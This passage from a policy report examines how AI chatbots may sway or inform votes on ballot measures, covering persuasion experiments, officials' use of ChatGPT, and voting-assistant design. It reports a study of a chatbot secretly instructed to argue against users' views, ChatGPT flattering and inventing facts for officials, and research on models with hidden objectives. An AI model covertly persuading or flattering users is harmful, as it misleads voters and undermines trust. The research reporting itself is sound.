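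Support for policies changed less consistently. Summaries that stressed harms reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries that stressed benefits increased it by 0.04, an increase that could be due to chance. The two effects did not differ enough to show that warnings about harm generally work better. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on support for policies.

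The Maryland and Washington researchers deliberately used one-sided summaries. Their results show how uneven summaries, like those AlgorithmWatch CH's researcher described in Switzerland, could influence people, but not how a balanced summary would.

### Eight weeks of hints compared with one conversation

No published field experiment appears to have measured how chatbots affect a real public vote. The closest evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a purpose-built chatbot that could search the web and help with everyday tasks. After four weeks, the study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the chatbot for another eight weeks.

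Some participants used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others used a normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. They also treated a proposed payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure, counting neutral answers as No votes. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 21-point change is large partly because a shift between neutral and mild support, in either direction,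 counted as a changed vote.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Among people who received the arguments, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

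These results are reassuring about companies that might slip politics into conversations about holidays or spreadsheets. They are less reassuring about a voter who asks what a ballot measure would do, because she raises the subject herself and wants to hear about it. Her conversation resembles the open one in that respect, but an ordinary chatbot has no instruction to oppose her.

Velez and colleagues argue that people rarely discuss elections or voting with AI systems. They cite Anthropic's finding that these topics came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and that requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01%. But a low share of conversations can still involve many voters, because someone who has 100 conversations before a vote could ask how to fill out the ballot in just one of them.

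### A worked example

The possible effect on a result depends on how many voters use a system and how far it moves them:

change in the Yes share = share of voters who use the system × net change in the Yes share among them

If 10% of voters use a system that lowers their Yes share by four percentage points, the overall Yes share falls by 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points. The Swiss law on civilian service passed in June 2026 with 52.5% voting Yes. A shift of this size would have reduced the Yes share to 52.1%, and the law would still have passed.

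The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Use.** Ten percent of those who vote consult the system about the measure. The UK AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. The American figure for October 2026 was 8% of adults. No comparable figure exists for the Swiss vote.
- **Votes.** The four points are votes, not points on an opinion scale. Out of 100 users, there are four fewer Yes voters and four more No voters than there would have been otherwise.
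- **Direction.** The influence runs the same way for all users. If 70% used systems that moved votes towards No and 30% used systems that moved them equally far towards Yes, the net shift would be only 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16 points.
- **Comparison.** The change is measured against what the same people would have done without the system. Some would have read a newspaper with a slant of its own.
- **Timing and turnout.** The effect lasts until people vote, and the system does not change who votes.
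- **Other people.** Users do not persuade their families, and campaigns do not respond to the shift.

The No side would have needed to gain more than 2.5 percentage points to reverse the Swiss result. The table shows how many voters would have had to use an AI system for that to happen.

| Net change among users | Share of voters who would have to use it |
|---|---|
| 4 points | More than 62.5% |
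| 10 points | More than 25% |
| 21 points, as in the open conversation about basic income | More than about 12% |

If a system moves its users' votes by four points and 10% of voters use it, the overall result shifts by 0.4 points. A slant against a measure would then defeat it only if it would otherwise have won with less than 50.4%. Even the Swiss initiative on married couples' taxes, which got 49.2% in 2016, would have needed twice that shift in its favour to reach 50%. A commonly used system with a modest slant is therefore unlikely to decide most votes at present. Wider use could change this quickly, and so could a large slant on an obscure measure.

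### Four objections to the experiments

Conversations with AI can change political behaviour as well as survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The tests respond to sceptics' objection that researchers usually measure survey answers, which people can change without effort.

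Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed attitudes most but increased petition signing least, though still by 16.2 points. Signing increased mainly among people who already agreed with the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who did not. A chatbot could affect a vote in either way, by converting an opponent or by getting a supporter to return a ballot. The petition results show that AI can affect more than survey answers, but they don't provide a reliable way to estimate how many votes a given shift in opinion would change.

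The objection that researchers paid participants for their attention is stronger. Few voters would agree to a six-minute debate with a campaign's chatbot, and Velez and colleagues' results show how much persuasion depends on getting the conversation started. But participants in the large British study could stop after two exchanges and still get their fee, and they averaged seven. Voters who ask an AI system about a measure also choose the subject themselves. The objection therefore weakens the case that campaigns can persuade unwilling voters, but it does less to show that people who seek advice are safe from slanted advice.

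Effects also fade. In the British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, similar to the third in the American presidential experiment. Fading matters less when people consult a chatbot only days before a vote, as many Dutch voters do with voting advice applications, because they have little time to forget what they read. Even after a month, a third of a 12-point shift would be four points.

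Finally, outside an experiment, rival messages from advertisements, friends and newspapers may undo a chatbot's influence, and if both campaigns use persuasive AI, the effects may partly cancel out. The presidential experiment reflects some of this competition, because participants heard from both sides before the conversation and during the following month. But an obscure ballot measure may attract little advertising or news coverage, so a voter may hear nothing that contradicts the chatbot.

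Telling people that a chatbot will try to persuade them can also reduce its influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning before the conversation helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on British policy issues chosen because AI conversations had previously shifted opinions on them. But a company can't disclose a lean that its chatbot picked up in training if the company doesn't know about it.

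## Officials who consult AI systems on ballot measures

If an official uses a chatbot to write the text on the ballot, even voters who never use one may read its words. Small changes to that text can cause a dispute even without AI. California's Proposition 39 of 2026 would require voters to show government-issued identification. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, describes how the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, changed the official wording. The earlier version was "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". Bonta replaced it with "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". Supporters sued. *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that Bonta's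 office denied misleading voters. A judge sided with the office in August, and the campaign appealed.

### Where officials shape a vote

Officials have the most visible influence when they draft a measure's title or short summary. In Michigan, the director of elections writes up to 100 words on each statewide measure, and a state board has to approve them, according to the State Bar of Michigan. Officials also write longer analyses. In Arizona, a council of state lawmakers writes the analysis, which goes in a pamphlet to every household with a registered voter, as the Arizona Supreme Court's *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro* (2025) explains. The law requires the analysis to be impartial, but lawmakers can have a stake in the result. In July 2026, a lawsuit accused the council of favouring the legislature's own proposal over a citizens' initiative (*Verified Complaint for Special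 Action, Mandamus, and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

Officials also estimate what measures would cost, and an AI error in an estimate can spread widely because both campaigns and the press repeat official figures. In a similar case that did not involve a ballot measure, a school superintendent in Alaska criticised the state's funding of home schooling in September 2025 using spending figures from an AI summary on a website. The figures were for Galena, Illinois, not Galena, Alaska. He acknowledged the mistake and promised to correct it, according to the Mat-Su Sentinel's *Mat-Su superintendent cites incorrect data in homeschool funding presentation after AI use* (2025).

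Some governments and councils recommend how to vote on ballot measures, and election offices answer voters' questions. A mistake on an election office's website can mislead thousands of people, far more than the same mistake made to one caller on the telephone.

### Why an official's reliance differs from a voter's

A slanted phrase on the ballot reaches every voter, while a voter who follows bad advice misdirects only one vote. If the phrase lowers the Yes share by one percentage point, a chatbot that 8% of voters consult would have to lower the Yes share among its users by 12.5 points to have the same effect (0.08 × 12.5 = 1).

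Voters also rely on official text to check what chatbots tell them. If a clerk drafts a ballot measure's official summary with the same chatbot a voter uses, both may contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. Other chatbots may then cite the official page, which makes the mistake look better supported.

Officials act for people on both sides of a measure and owe them reasons. A voter may vote No because Claude suggested it without explaining herself to anyone, but a clerk who writes that a tax would "protect" the fire service has to be able to point to the clause that protects it. The clerk can use a chatbot to shorten her sentences, but she can't defer to it on what the measure does.

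Officials have a good reason to want help with drafting. Ballotpedia (2025) calculated that the average ballot title of 2025 required 21 years of education to read, up from 15 in 2019. The formula it used measures only features such as word and sentence length, which a chatbot can reduce in seconds. But the Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* warns that such scores are easy to improve without making a question clearer. For example, a chatbot could lower the reading level by dropping an important exception.

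### Campaigning with public money

In June 1974, Californians approved a $250 million bond for parks and for recreational and historical facilities. A taxpayer, Sam Stanson, sued the director of the state parks department, William Penn Mott Jr., for spending public money to promote it. The sum was $5,000, according to the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Foundation.

The California Supreme Court's *Stanson v. Mott* (1976) held that a public agency may not spend public funds on one side of an election campaign unless the legislature has authorised it to. The state parks department could inform voters about a park bond, but it had to present the relevant facts fairly. The court did not decide whether the department had broken this rule, only that the trial court had been wrong to dismiss Stanson's complaint.

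Information about a ballot measure can be hard to distinguish from promotion. Before a vote on repealing a tax on utilities, the city of Salinas published material telling residents which services it would cut if the tax ended. This gave them an obvious reason to keep the tax, but in 2009 the California Supreme Court accepted the material as information.

Under these rulings, a clerk may use a city chatbot account to get an explanation of a bond measure. If she asks for the strongest argument for a Yes vote and posts the answer on the city's website, she is probably campaigning. Her staff time counts as a public resource even if the chatbot costs the city almost nothing. The Institute for Local Government's *Ballot Measures and Public Agencies* cites a case in which a county supervisor committed a crime by diverting staff time to political purposes. A clerk could also campaign by accident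 if she asks for neutral text, gets promotional text and publishes it without reading it.

Rules on official advocacy vary by country. Swiss authorities may recommend how to vote, as the federal government does in its booklet, but may not run a one-sided campaign for their own proposals.

### What officials have done with chatbots

No confirmed case of an official using a chatbot to write a ballot title, summary, cost estimate or analysis appears to have become public between 2024 and 2026. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because officials rarely say when they have used AI. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), two news organisations obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington State. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated documents, but none of the records Sanford reviewed mentioned AI.

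The logs came mainly from Everett and Bellingham, and most concern ordinary office work such as letters, speeches and summaries of public comments. Bellingham's communications director said that many communications staff use ChatGPT to make technical language more readable, and that she saw no need to disclose this. A clerk could easily think the same about using it on a ballot summary.

One log concerns an election for office rather than a ballot measure. A city employee gave ChatGPT a link to the campaign website of their boss's opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that candidate. Washington law bars public employees from using public resources to support or oppose candidates or ballot measures, as the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Wenatchee School District 246 Officials* notes in an unrelated case. Sanford reports no finding that this request broke the law.

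The most detailed record comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), a reporter sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments. Only Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, supplied a full history, which contained 1,974 ChatGPT sessions. In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and the council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March. By May, the city was considering suspending it for 90 days because staff had decided it needed more work, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The city manager apologised in the public notice.

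The Kingsland council could suspend its ordinance and try again. An election office can't recall a ballot question after people have voted on it.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that Representative Anna Paulina Luna used Claude for language in a defence bill and accidentally pasted some of its advice into the public record. The known uses in election offices are more modest. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission describes five in *AI in Action* (2026), including social media posts, schedules for poll workers and turnout forecasts. None of them involves wording ballot measures. The commission advises offices new to AI not to start with legal determinations.

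### Experiments on public servants

Researchers studied officials' reliance on algorithms before chatbots became common in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias, though they may still have relied too much on both.

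In one of the experiments with ordinary citizens, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it among the civil servants, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had just made officials more careful. In a smaller experiment, *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust.

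On a ballot measure, this kind of selectivity could be more harmful than blind trust. A clerk who thinks the city needs a tax may read a draft that stresses the tax's benefits, judge it accurate and stop checking.

Chatbots may make this worse because they adapt to the user. In Sanford's logs, ChatGPT praised city reports as "excellent" and "well-crafted", although OpenAI later made the chatbot less flattering. Language models also write the text itself, while the algorithms in the Dutch experiments only gave a prediction. Planted errors misled physicians in the trial, so professional training may not protect officials enough.

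In the Washington logs, staff caught some of ChatGPT's errors, including an invented state law and made-up passenger figures for an airport. ChatGPT also described 29 public comments on a city plan as worried about rapid development, until an employee objected that most seemed to support more housing. Everett's council later approved a plan with long passages from ChatGPT, and the published version contained no apparent factual errors. But many people had reviewed that plan, and the logs show only the mistakes that staff noticed. Review can fail when officials have less time. KVPR (2025) reports that an official in California's third-largest school district admitted she had moved "too quickly under pressure" and had not fact-checked an AI-generated document. Election offices face similar pressure before ballots go to print.

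### A 75-word summary of a tax measure

Suppose a city votes on raising its sales tax from 8.5% to 9% for nine years. The increase would bring in an estimated $6 million a year for the general fund, which the council can spend on any city service. The council says it wants to spend the money on roads and the fire service. The ballot wording can have at most 75 words, the limit for local measures in California according to Borenstein's *How to easily explain cost of California local tax measures to voters*.

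The clerk uploads the staff report that persuaded the council to propose the tax and asks a chatbot for a neutral summary. The report mostly describes potholes and ageing fire engines, so the summary may do the same, even though nobody intends a slant. Each part of the summary can also be worded in different ways.

| Part of the summary | Wording that helps Yes | Wording that helps No | More neutral wording |
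|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the increase | "half a cent on each dollar" | "a 5.9% increase in the sales tax" | "from 8.5% to 9%" |
| Revenue | "$6 million a year for our city" | "$54 million in new taxes" | "an estimated $6 million a year" |
| Use of the money | "to protect fire services and repair roads" | "for anything the council wants" | "for any city service" |
| Annual audit | "with strict independent oversight" | No mention | "an outside auditor would report each year" |

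The numbers are correct. The increase of half a percentage point is 5.9% of the current 8.5%, and $6 million a year for nine years is $54 million. The clearest falsehood is the promise to protect fire services and repair roads, because the measure doesn't require the council to do either.

A more neutral summary in exactly 75 words could read:

> Measure A would raise the city's sales tax from 8.5% to 9% for nine years. The city estimates that the increase would raise $6 million a year. The money would go into the general fund, which the council can spend on any city service. The council has said it intends to spend the money on roads and fire services, but the measure does not require this. An outside auditor would report on the spending each year.

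Both campaigns could still object. Opponents might say that a promise with no legal force doesn't belong on the ballot. Supporters might say that voters need to know what the tax is for, and the Center for Civic Design agrees that tax questions may need to state the tax's purpose. The clerk has to decide herself whether to include the promise and be ready to explain her decision.

### Which checks would catch a slant

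The clerk's best first check is to compare every sentence with the measure, which would expose the false promise about fire services. She could also prevent much of the slant by giving the chatbot the legal text instead of the staff report. The Election Assistance Commission suggests testing an AI method on cases with known answers, so the clerk could have the chatbot summarise a few past measures and compare the results with the wording voters saw.

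Staff have a reason to do this work when they are named as authors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Ballot Analysis 2026* (2026) lists four staff members responsible for the analysis of one initiative. If a resident asks why the summary uses the phrase "half a cent", a named author has to answer and would be embarrassed to say that a chatbot wrote it.

Records of prompts and outputs show whether a slant came from the request or from the chatbot. The Election Assistance Commission advises offices to keep both, and cities in Washington have released theirs as public records. KPUG reports that those records led to allegations that a Bellingham employee had used ChatGPT to write bidding requirements that would "favor" one company over another. The finished requirements alone might not have revealed this. But Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that some of her chats no longer existed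 because she had not been logged in.

Review by both campaigns is the best way to catch wording that is true but slanted, because each side looks for phrases that hurt it. Colorado sent out its draft on 25 June 2026 and accepted comments until 2 July. After critics called a proposed ballot caption biased, the council in East Lansing, Michigan, replaced it with a milder one, according to East Lansing Info's *Council Approves Toned Down Caption to be Placed on Ballot*. If an obscure local tax has no organised opposition, the clerk may have to invite a sceptical resident to comment. She should also read the comments herself, because ChatGPT misread the 29 comments in Everett.

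Courts are the last safeguard, and they mostly catch clear errors. On 7 August 2026, a court ruled that Arizona's secretary of state had wrongly described a measure by referring to another proposal on the ballot instead of existing law (Fischer, *Ruling*, 2026). Days later, the state's supreme court rejected the lawmakers' analysis of an initiative on school vouchers (KAWC, 2026). But in 2024 the same court had allowed the phrase "unborn human being" in the analysis of an abortion measure, although the measure's supporters called it a watchword of their opponents (KJZZ, 2024).

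The court also upheld the wording for a measure on election rules because it was "not false or clearly misleading" (quoted in Fischer, 2026, *Court OKs ballot language on election law initiative*). A judge applying that standard to the sales tax would probably strike "to protect fire services" but keep "half a cent on each dollar".

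## Safeguards in the design of voting assistants

A voting assistant can avoid many factual errors if its builders limit it to documents they trust, such as an official voter guide. But it will probably also repeat the guide's wording, such as a clerk's description of a tax increase as "half a cent on each dollar".

### How an assistant answers from official sources

Most assistants of this kind work in four steps:

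1. The builders choose the documents, such as the guide and the full text of each measure, and split them into short passages.
2. When a voter asks a question, software searches for the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model receives the question and these passages, with an instruction to answer only from them and to link each claim to its passage.
4. If the passages don't contain the answer, the assistant tells the voter so, ideally with a link to an office that can help.

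| Step | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents | Reliance on outdated or unreliable websites | The official text is slanted, wrong or silent on the question |
| Finding passages | Answers based on old law in the model's training data | The search misses an exception on another page |
| Answering with links | Invented facts that nobody can trace | The model misreads a passage or stresses one side |
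| Declining | Guesses | The assistant declines although the guide has the answer, or answers although it doesn't |

A chatbot's summary can mislead without inventing anything. Ash and colleagues print a conversation with BallotBot, a Californian chatbot, about Proposition 32, which would have raised the state's minimum wage to $18 an hour. BallotBot's first answer included the opponents' warning about job losses. It gave the official estimate, that the number of jobs could rise or fall by less than a quarter of 1%, only in its third answer, after the user had asked about jobs directly. A voter who stopped after the first answer would have seen the warning but not the estimate.

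The third answer also stated that lawmakers had considered the job losses. Its only support was the opponents' argument and the report of the Legislative Analyst, who is not a lawmaker. A link beside the claim would have made it easier to notice that the sources did not support it.

An official guide can also contain text that officials did not write. In Oregon, a software engineer used AI to simulate citizen juries weighing ballot measures, and the results appeared in the voters' guide, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *AI juries assess pros, cons of ballot measures* (2026). An assistant restricted to that guide could repeat an AI jury's conclusions as official information unless its builders labelled each passage with its author.

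A test from a party election suggests the remaining errors can be common. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) compared two German assistants' descriptions of party positions with the parties' own answers to the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat. One assistant deviated in about a quarter of cases and the other in more than half. Some deviations may not be errors by the assistants, because a party's manifesto may not address a statement. One of the two, Wahl.Chat, also searched the web, so it was not restricted to official documents.

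### The BallotBot experiment

In October 2024, Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 Californians through an online survey platform. They randomly assigned each person to Proposition 32, to Proposition 33, which would have let cities expand rent control, or to Proposition 36, which increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half used BallotBot, and the other half used a digital version of the official guide.

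Participants could consult their source while answering two basic questions, covered in the guide's opening pages, and three in-depth questions about later material. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Those who returned a week later took another quiz without either source.

| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
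| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | 58.1 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | 60.8 seconds |
| Correct answers a week later | 66.2% | 65.9% |

BallotBot raised accuracy on in-depth questions by 18% and cut the time they took by 10%. Its users were slower on basic questions, but the other differences on basic questions, and those a week later, could easily be due to chance. Over all five questions, BallotBot saved only about ten seconds in five minutes. The time saved on in-depth questions is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a scale that gives very slow answers less influence.

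BallotBot users were about half as likely to give a wrong in-depth answer with high confidence. But they also gave less than half as many wrong answers overall, so this does not show that they were better at recognising their mistakes.

The quiz partly tested BallotBot instead of its users, because participants pasted quiz questions into it 2,376 times. The 732 people in the BallotBot group were asked 3,660 quiz questions in total, so they may have pasted nearly two-thirds of them. This may help explain why they knew no more a week later. Lasting knowledge matters less to a voter who consults the assistant while filling in her ballot, but she still needs accurate answers.

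The researchers scored some campaign arguments as correct answers. On Proposition 32, participants earned money for answering that a higher minimum wage would benefit local economies through more spending and job creation. The researchers marked "It will hurt smaller businesses by raising costs" as wrong on the same question, although on another question they counted a fall in local businesses' profits as correct. A high score therefore shows that people found statements in the guide, but not that they could tell an official estimate from a campaign's claim.

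BallotBot may also have made people more curious. At the end of the survey, 11.6% of its users opened material on another proposition, compared with 6.8% of those with the guide. BallotBot users also spent 80% longer looking up a question of their own, which the researchers interpret as greater engagement. But they were no more likely to find the answer, so the chatbot may have just been slower for this task.

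The BallotBot experiment found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but this is weak evidence that the assistant was neutral. BallotBot users were nine percentage points more likely to report a Yes vote on Proposition 36. That estimate is based on only 240 people, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 3-point fall to a 21-point rise.

The sample was 54% Democratic and 17% Republican, and about 80% had a college education. By the post-election survey, 38% of participants had dropped out. BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same passages. The experiment compared BallotBot only with the official guide, so it can't show whether voters would do better with such an assistant than with ChatGPT.

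### Chatbots inside voting advice applications

Dutch researchers have tested a more tightly controlled design in which people write every answer in advance. For *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026) added a chatbot to a copy of StemWijzer, the Dutch voting advice application. Users could click buttons to get the meaning of a term, the current situation, or arguments for and against each of 30 political statements. They could also type questions. AI identified what they were asking, but the chatbot could reply only with text that the researchers had written and checked.

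All three experiments concerned party elections. In the first, 93 students used either the chatbot version or a version without background information before the 2023 parliamentary election. Chatbot users felt better informed but scored no higher on a test of facts. They skipped statements or answered "neither" 13.6% of the time, compared with 18.8% in the other group. More definite answers may produce a better match with a party, unless people are just more confident about issues they still don't understand.

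An earlier experiment, Kamoen and Liebrecht's *I Need a CAVAA* (2022), found a gain in factual knowledge, but the two versions it compared also differed in layout, which may have influenced the result. The second of the newer experiments, with 144 people recruited in places such as hairdressers' and tattoo shops, again found no such gain.

The third experiment tested whether the chat format itself helps. Before the 2024 European election, Kamoen and colleagues gave 159 people either the chatbot or the same information behind ordinary buttons on the page. Users rated the two versions about equally, but those with the buttons looked up information more often. Kamoen's *Enhancing Voter Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 148 students in which it made little difference whether the chatbot opened by itself or waited for a click.

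Human-written answers prevent the chatbot from inventing facts but limit which questions it can answer. In the first experiment, it correctly answered only 26 of 54 typed questions (48.1%). This design suits a ballot measure better than an election with 30 issues, because researchers could prepare answers to the most common questions about one text and let a language model answer the rest.

### The Stanford guide and VoteMate

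The 2024 Stanford experiment had a more realistic comparison group than BallotBot's, because participants without the AI guide used whatever source of election information they preferred. Stanford Impact Labs reports that those with the AI guide became more inclined to vote and less hostile towards the other party. They also rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people often can't tell when an AI answer is wrong.

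The Stanford team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit that runs a free AI ballot assistant. VoteMate (2026) announced a partnership with Ballotpedia and promised plain-language explanations of ballot measures and a version that news outlets and civic groups can put on their websites. The researchers plan to test whether VoteMate helps people make informed decisions and whether it is more accurate and neutral than leading general-purpose models. They have not yet published results. The team includes VoteMate's chief executive and a director at Ballotpedia, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

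### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini added for 2026

In 2024, the largest companies mostly kept their chatbots from answering election questions. Google restricted such answers in Gemini and its AI summaries, and OpenAI (2024) had ChatGPT refer people who asked about results to news agencies and election boards. By 2026, the companies had begun to answer these questions directly.

| Company | Voting logistics | Election results |
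|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data from Democracy Works inside ChatGPT, with links to official sources | Live counts from the Associated Press |
| Google | Data from state and local governments and Democracy Works in AI Mode, AI summaries and Gemini | Live counts from the Associated Press |
| Anthropic | A banner in Claude that links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service | Web search |

Democracy Works (2026) reports that it gives OpenAI data on polling places, registration and identification rules, and ballot information for elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people. It monitors changes with election officials, so it can pass on the news if an emergency closes a polling place. According to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), it provides Google with voting locations, deadlines and links to official sites. Richardson (2026), in *How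 we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, also describes Google's live vote counts.

These features address a weakness, since outdated rules caused many of the errors that auditors found. But none of the three companies describes data on what ballot measures would do, and vote counts arrive too late to help voters decide. If a voter asks ChatGPT whether a rent control measure would reduce construction, it still has to rely on its training or a web search.

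The companies could make more use of existing material. VoteMate has access to Ballotpedia's data on ballot measures, and official state guides are public. When someone asks about a state measure, ChatGPT could use the official guide first and label anything it adds from other sources.

Early voting had already begun when OpenAI announced on 20 October that the Democracy Works feature was live. On 2 November, the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Because all three companies use Democracy Works, an error in its data could appear in several chatbots at once, so confirming a deadline on the official site is safer than asking a second chatbot.

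Anthropic's banner works only if voters click it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also reports how often its models search the web when asked about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95%. Searching reduces the risk of an outdated answer, but the test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

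Other companies had done less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported in June that Meta's election statement did not cover its chatbot and that xAI had no clear election policy. Some election offices run their own assistants. The Arizona Secretary of State's Office offers one in English and Spanish that answers questions on topics such as registration and voting by mail. It is also called BallotBot but is unrelated to the Californian one.

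### Two-sided answers and the voter's priorities

An assistant that gives both sides' arguments without being asked reduces the chance that a voter hears only one side. This could also counter flattery. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select information that reinforces a user's existing views, which makes the user more confident without teaching them much.

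People seem to want arguments for and against. In the first Dutch experiment, users opened the pros and cons for 33% of statements, more often than any other information. Kamoen and colleagues always showed equal numbers of arguments, at most three per side, because a longer list on one side might influence users. However, they did not test two-sided answers against one-sided ones, so the experiments can't show how much presenting both sides protects voters from a slant.

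An assistant might also decide for voters which effects matter. Asking for their priorities first addresses this risk. *Designing a Personal Voting Guide* proposes a guide to referendums that people could adjust to their values, the sources they trust and the amount of detail they want. According to MovingWorlds, VoteMate's earlier design went further by scoring each ballot option on how well it fitted the voter's beliefs.

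In two experiments during Britain's 2024 general election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that voting advice applications shifted people's party preferences towards the advice and affected their votes. This influence makes errors in the matching more serious. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) cites research on the Swiss application Smartvote, which found that seemingly small choices about the questions and the formula substantially changed the recommendations.

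On Proposition 33, for example, an assistant might ask how much a voter cares about tenants' security and new construction. If it did not ask whether cities should set their own housing rules, it would miss some people's main reason for voting Yes. An open question such as "What matters most to you here?" would reduce this problem. The assistant should present the best arguments on both sides, including those against the voter's priorities, before suggesting which vote matches those priorities.

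### Visible uncertainty

Showing uncertainty can prevent false confidence, but an assistant has to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. If it cannot determine what a measure's text means, it should show the clause. When nobody knows what the measure would do, it should give the range of forecasts and name who made them. BallotBot's first answer on Proposition 32 should have included the official estimate of a small rise or fall in jobs.

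Evidence on whether general warnings help is mixed, but wording that matches a model's confidence has helped people judge which answers are likely to be wrong. No comparable experiment appears to have tested how voters use a range of forecasts for a ballot measure. A range could help voters or lead them to vote No as a precaution.

Declining to answer is the plainest way for an assistant to show uncertainty. In response to 746 of 6,805 queries (11%), BallotBot said that the requested information was not available. This is better than guessing, but users could not tell whether the guide it searched lacked the information or the search had failed. BallotBot could have named the guide and linked to the relevant chapter so that users could check for themselves.

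### Stable answers and access for auditors

If a company changes its chatbot during a campaign, an audit from the previous week may no longer apply, and two voters may get different explanations of the same measure. States United found inconsistent answers even to common questions about how to vote. Developers of a voting assistant could keep the model, its instructions and its documents unchanged from the day ballots go out until the vote, and publish any correction they have to make.

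Information about voting logistics must stay current because a polling place can move on election day, while the text of a measure stays the same. An assistant could therefore use live data for logistics and fixed sources for explanations. Even with fixed sources, a language model may word its answers differently each time. Prewritten answers, as in the Dutch experiments, avoid this for common questions. No study appears to have tested whether freezing an assistant improves votes, and a freeze would preserve any unnoticed errors.

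Giving auditors access to voting assistants makes the systems less opaque. The BallotBot team could count refusals and pasted questions because it ran the system and kept the logs. Outsiders can't do the same for ChatGPT. Anthropic's published test questions are useful, but auditors also need to test the version that voters use. Deeper access can reveal more, as Marks and colleagues found in their experiment on hidden objectives.

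Companies could let auditors test their systems with large numbers of invented voters. This would be less risky than sharing real voters' conversations, which can reveal how people intend to vote. Auditors would still need a sample of real questions, with names and other identifying details removed, to make sure that the invented voters ask similar ones.

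## Legal rules on voting advice and disclosure

Companies can adopt or drop most of these safeguards because few laws require them. Brazil forbids AI systems from recommending candidates. Elsewhere, some laws require companies to manage risks or disclose certain facts, and others restrict how campaigns use AI. Many of these rules don't apply to a chatbot answering a voter's private question, and some cover elections for office but not ballot measures.

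| What the rule demands | Example | Does it reach a chatbot's private answer? | Does it cover ballot measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | Brazil's election rules of March 2026 | Yes, even if the voter asks for advice | It names candidates and parties, not referendums |
| Risk management | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if the provider intends the system to influence votes | Yes |
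| Risk management | EU Digital Services Act | Only on very large services that the European Commission has designated | Probably, as part of "civic discourse" |
| Disclosure | EU AI Act, notice that the user faces an AI system | Yes, unless this is obvious | Yes, as on any subject |
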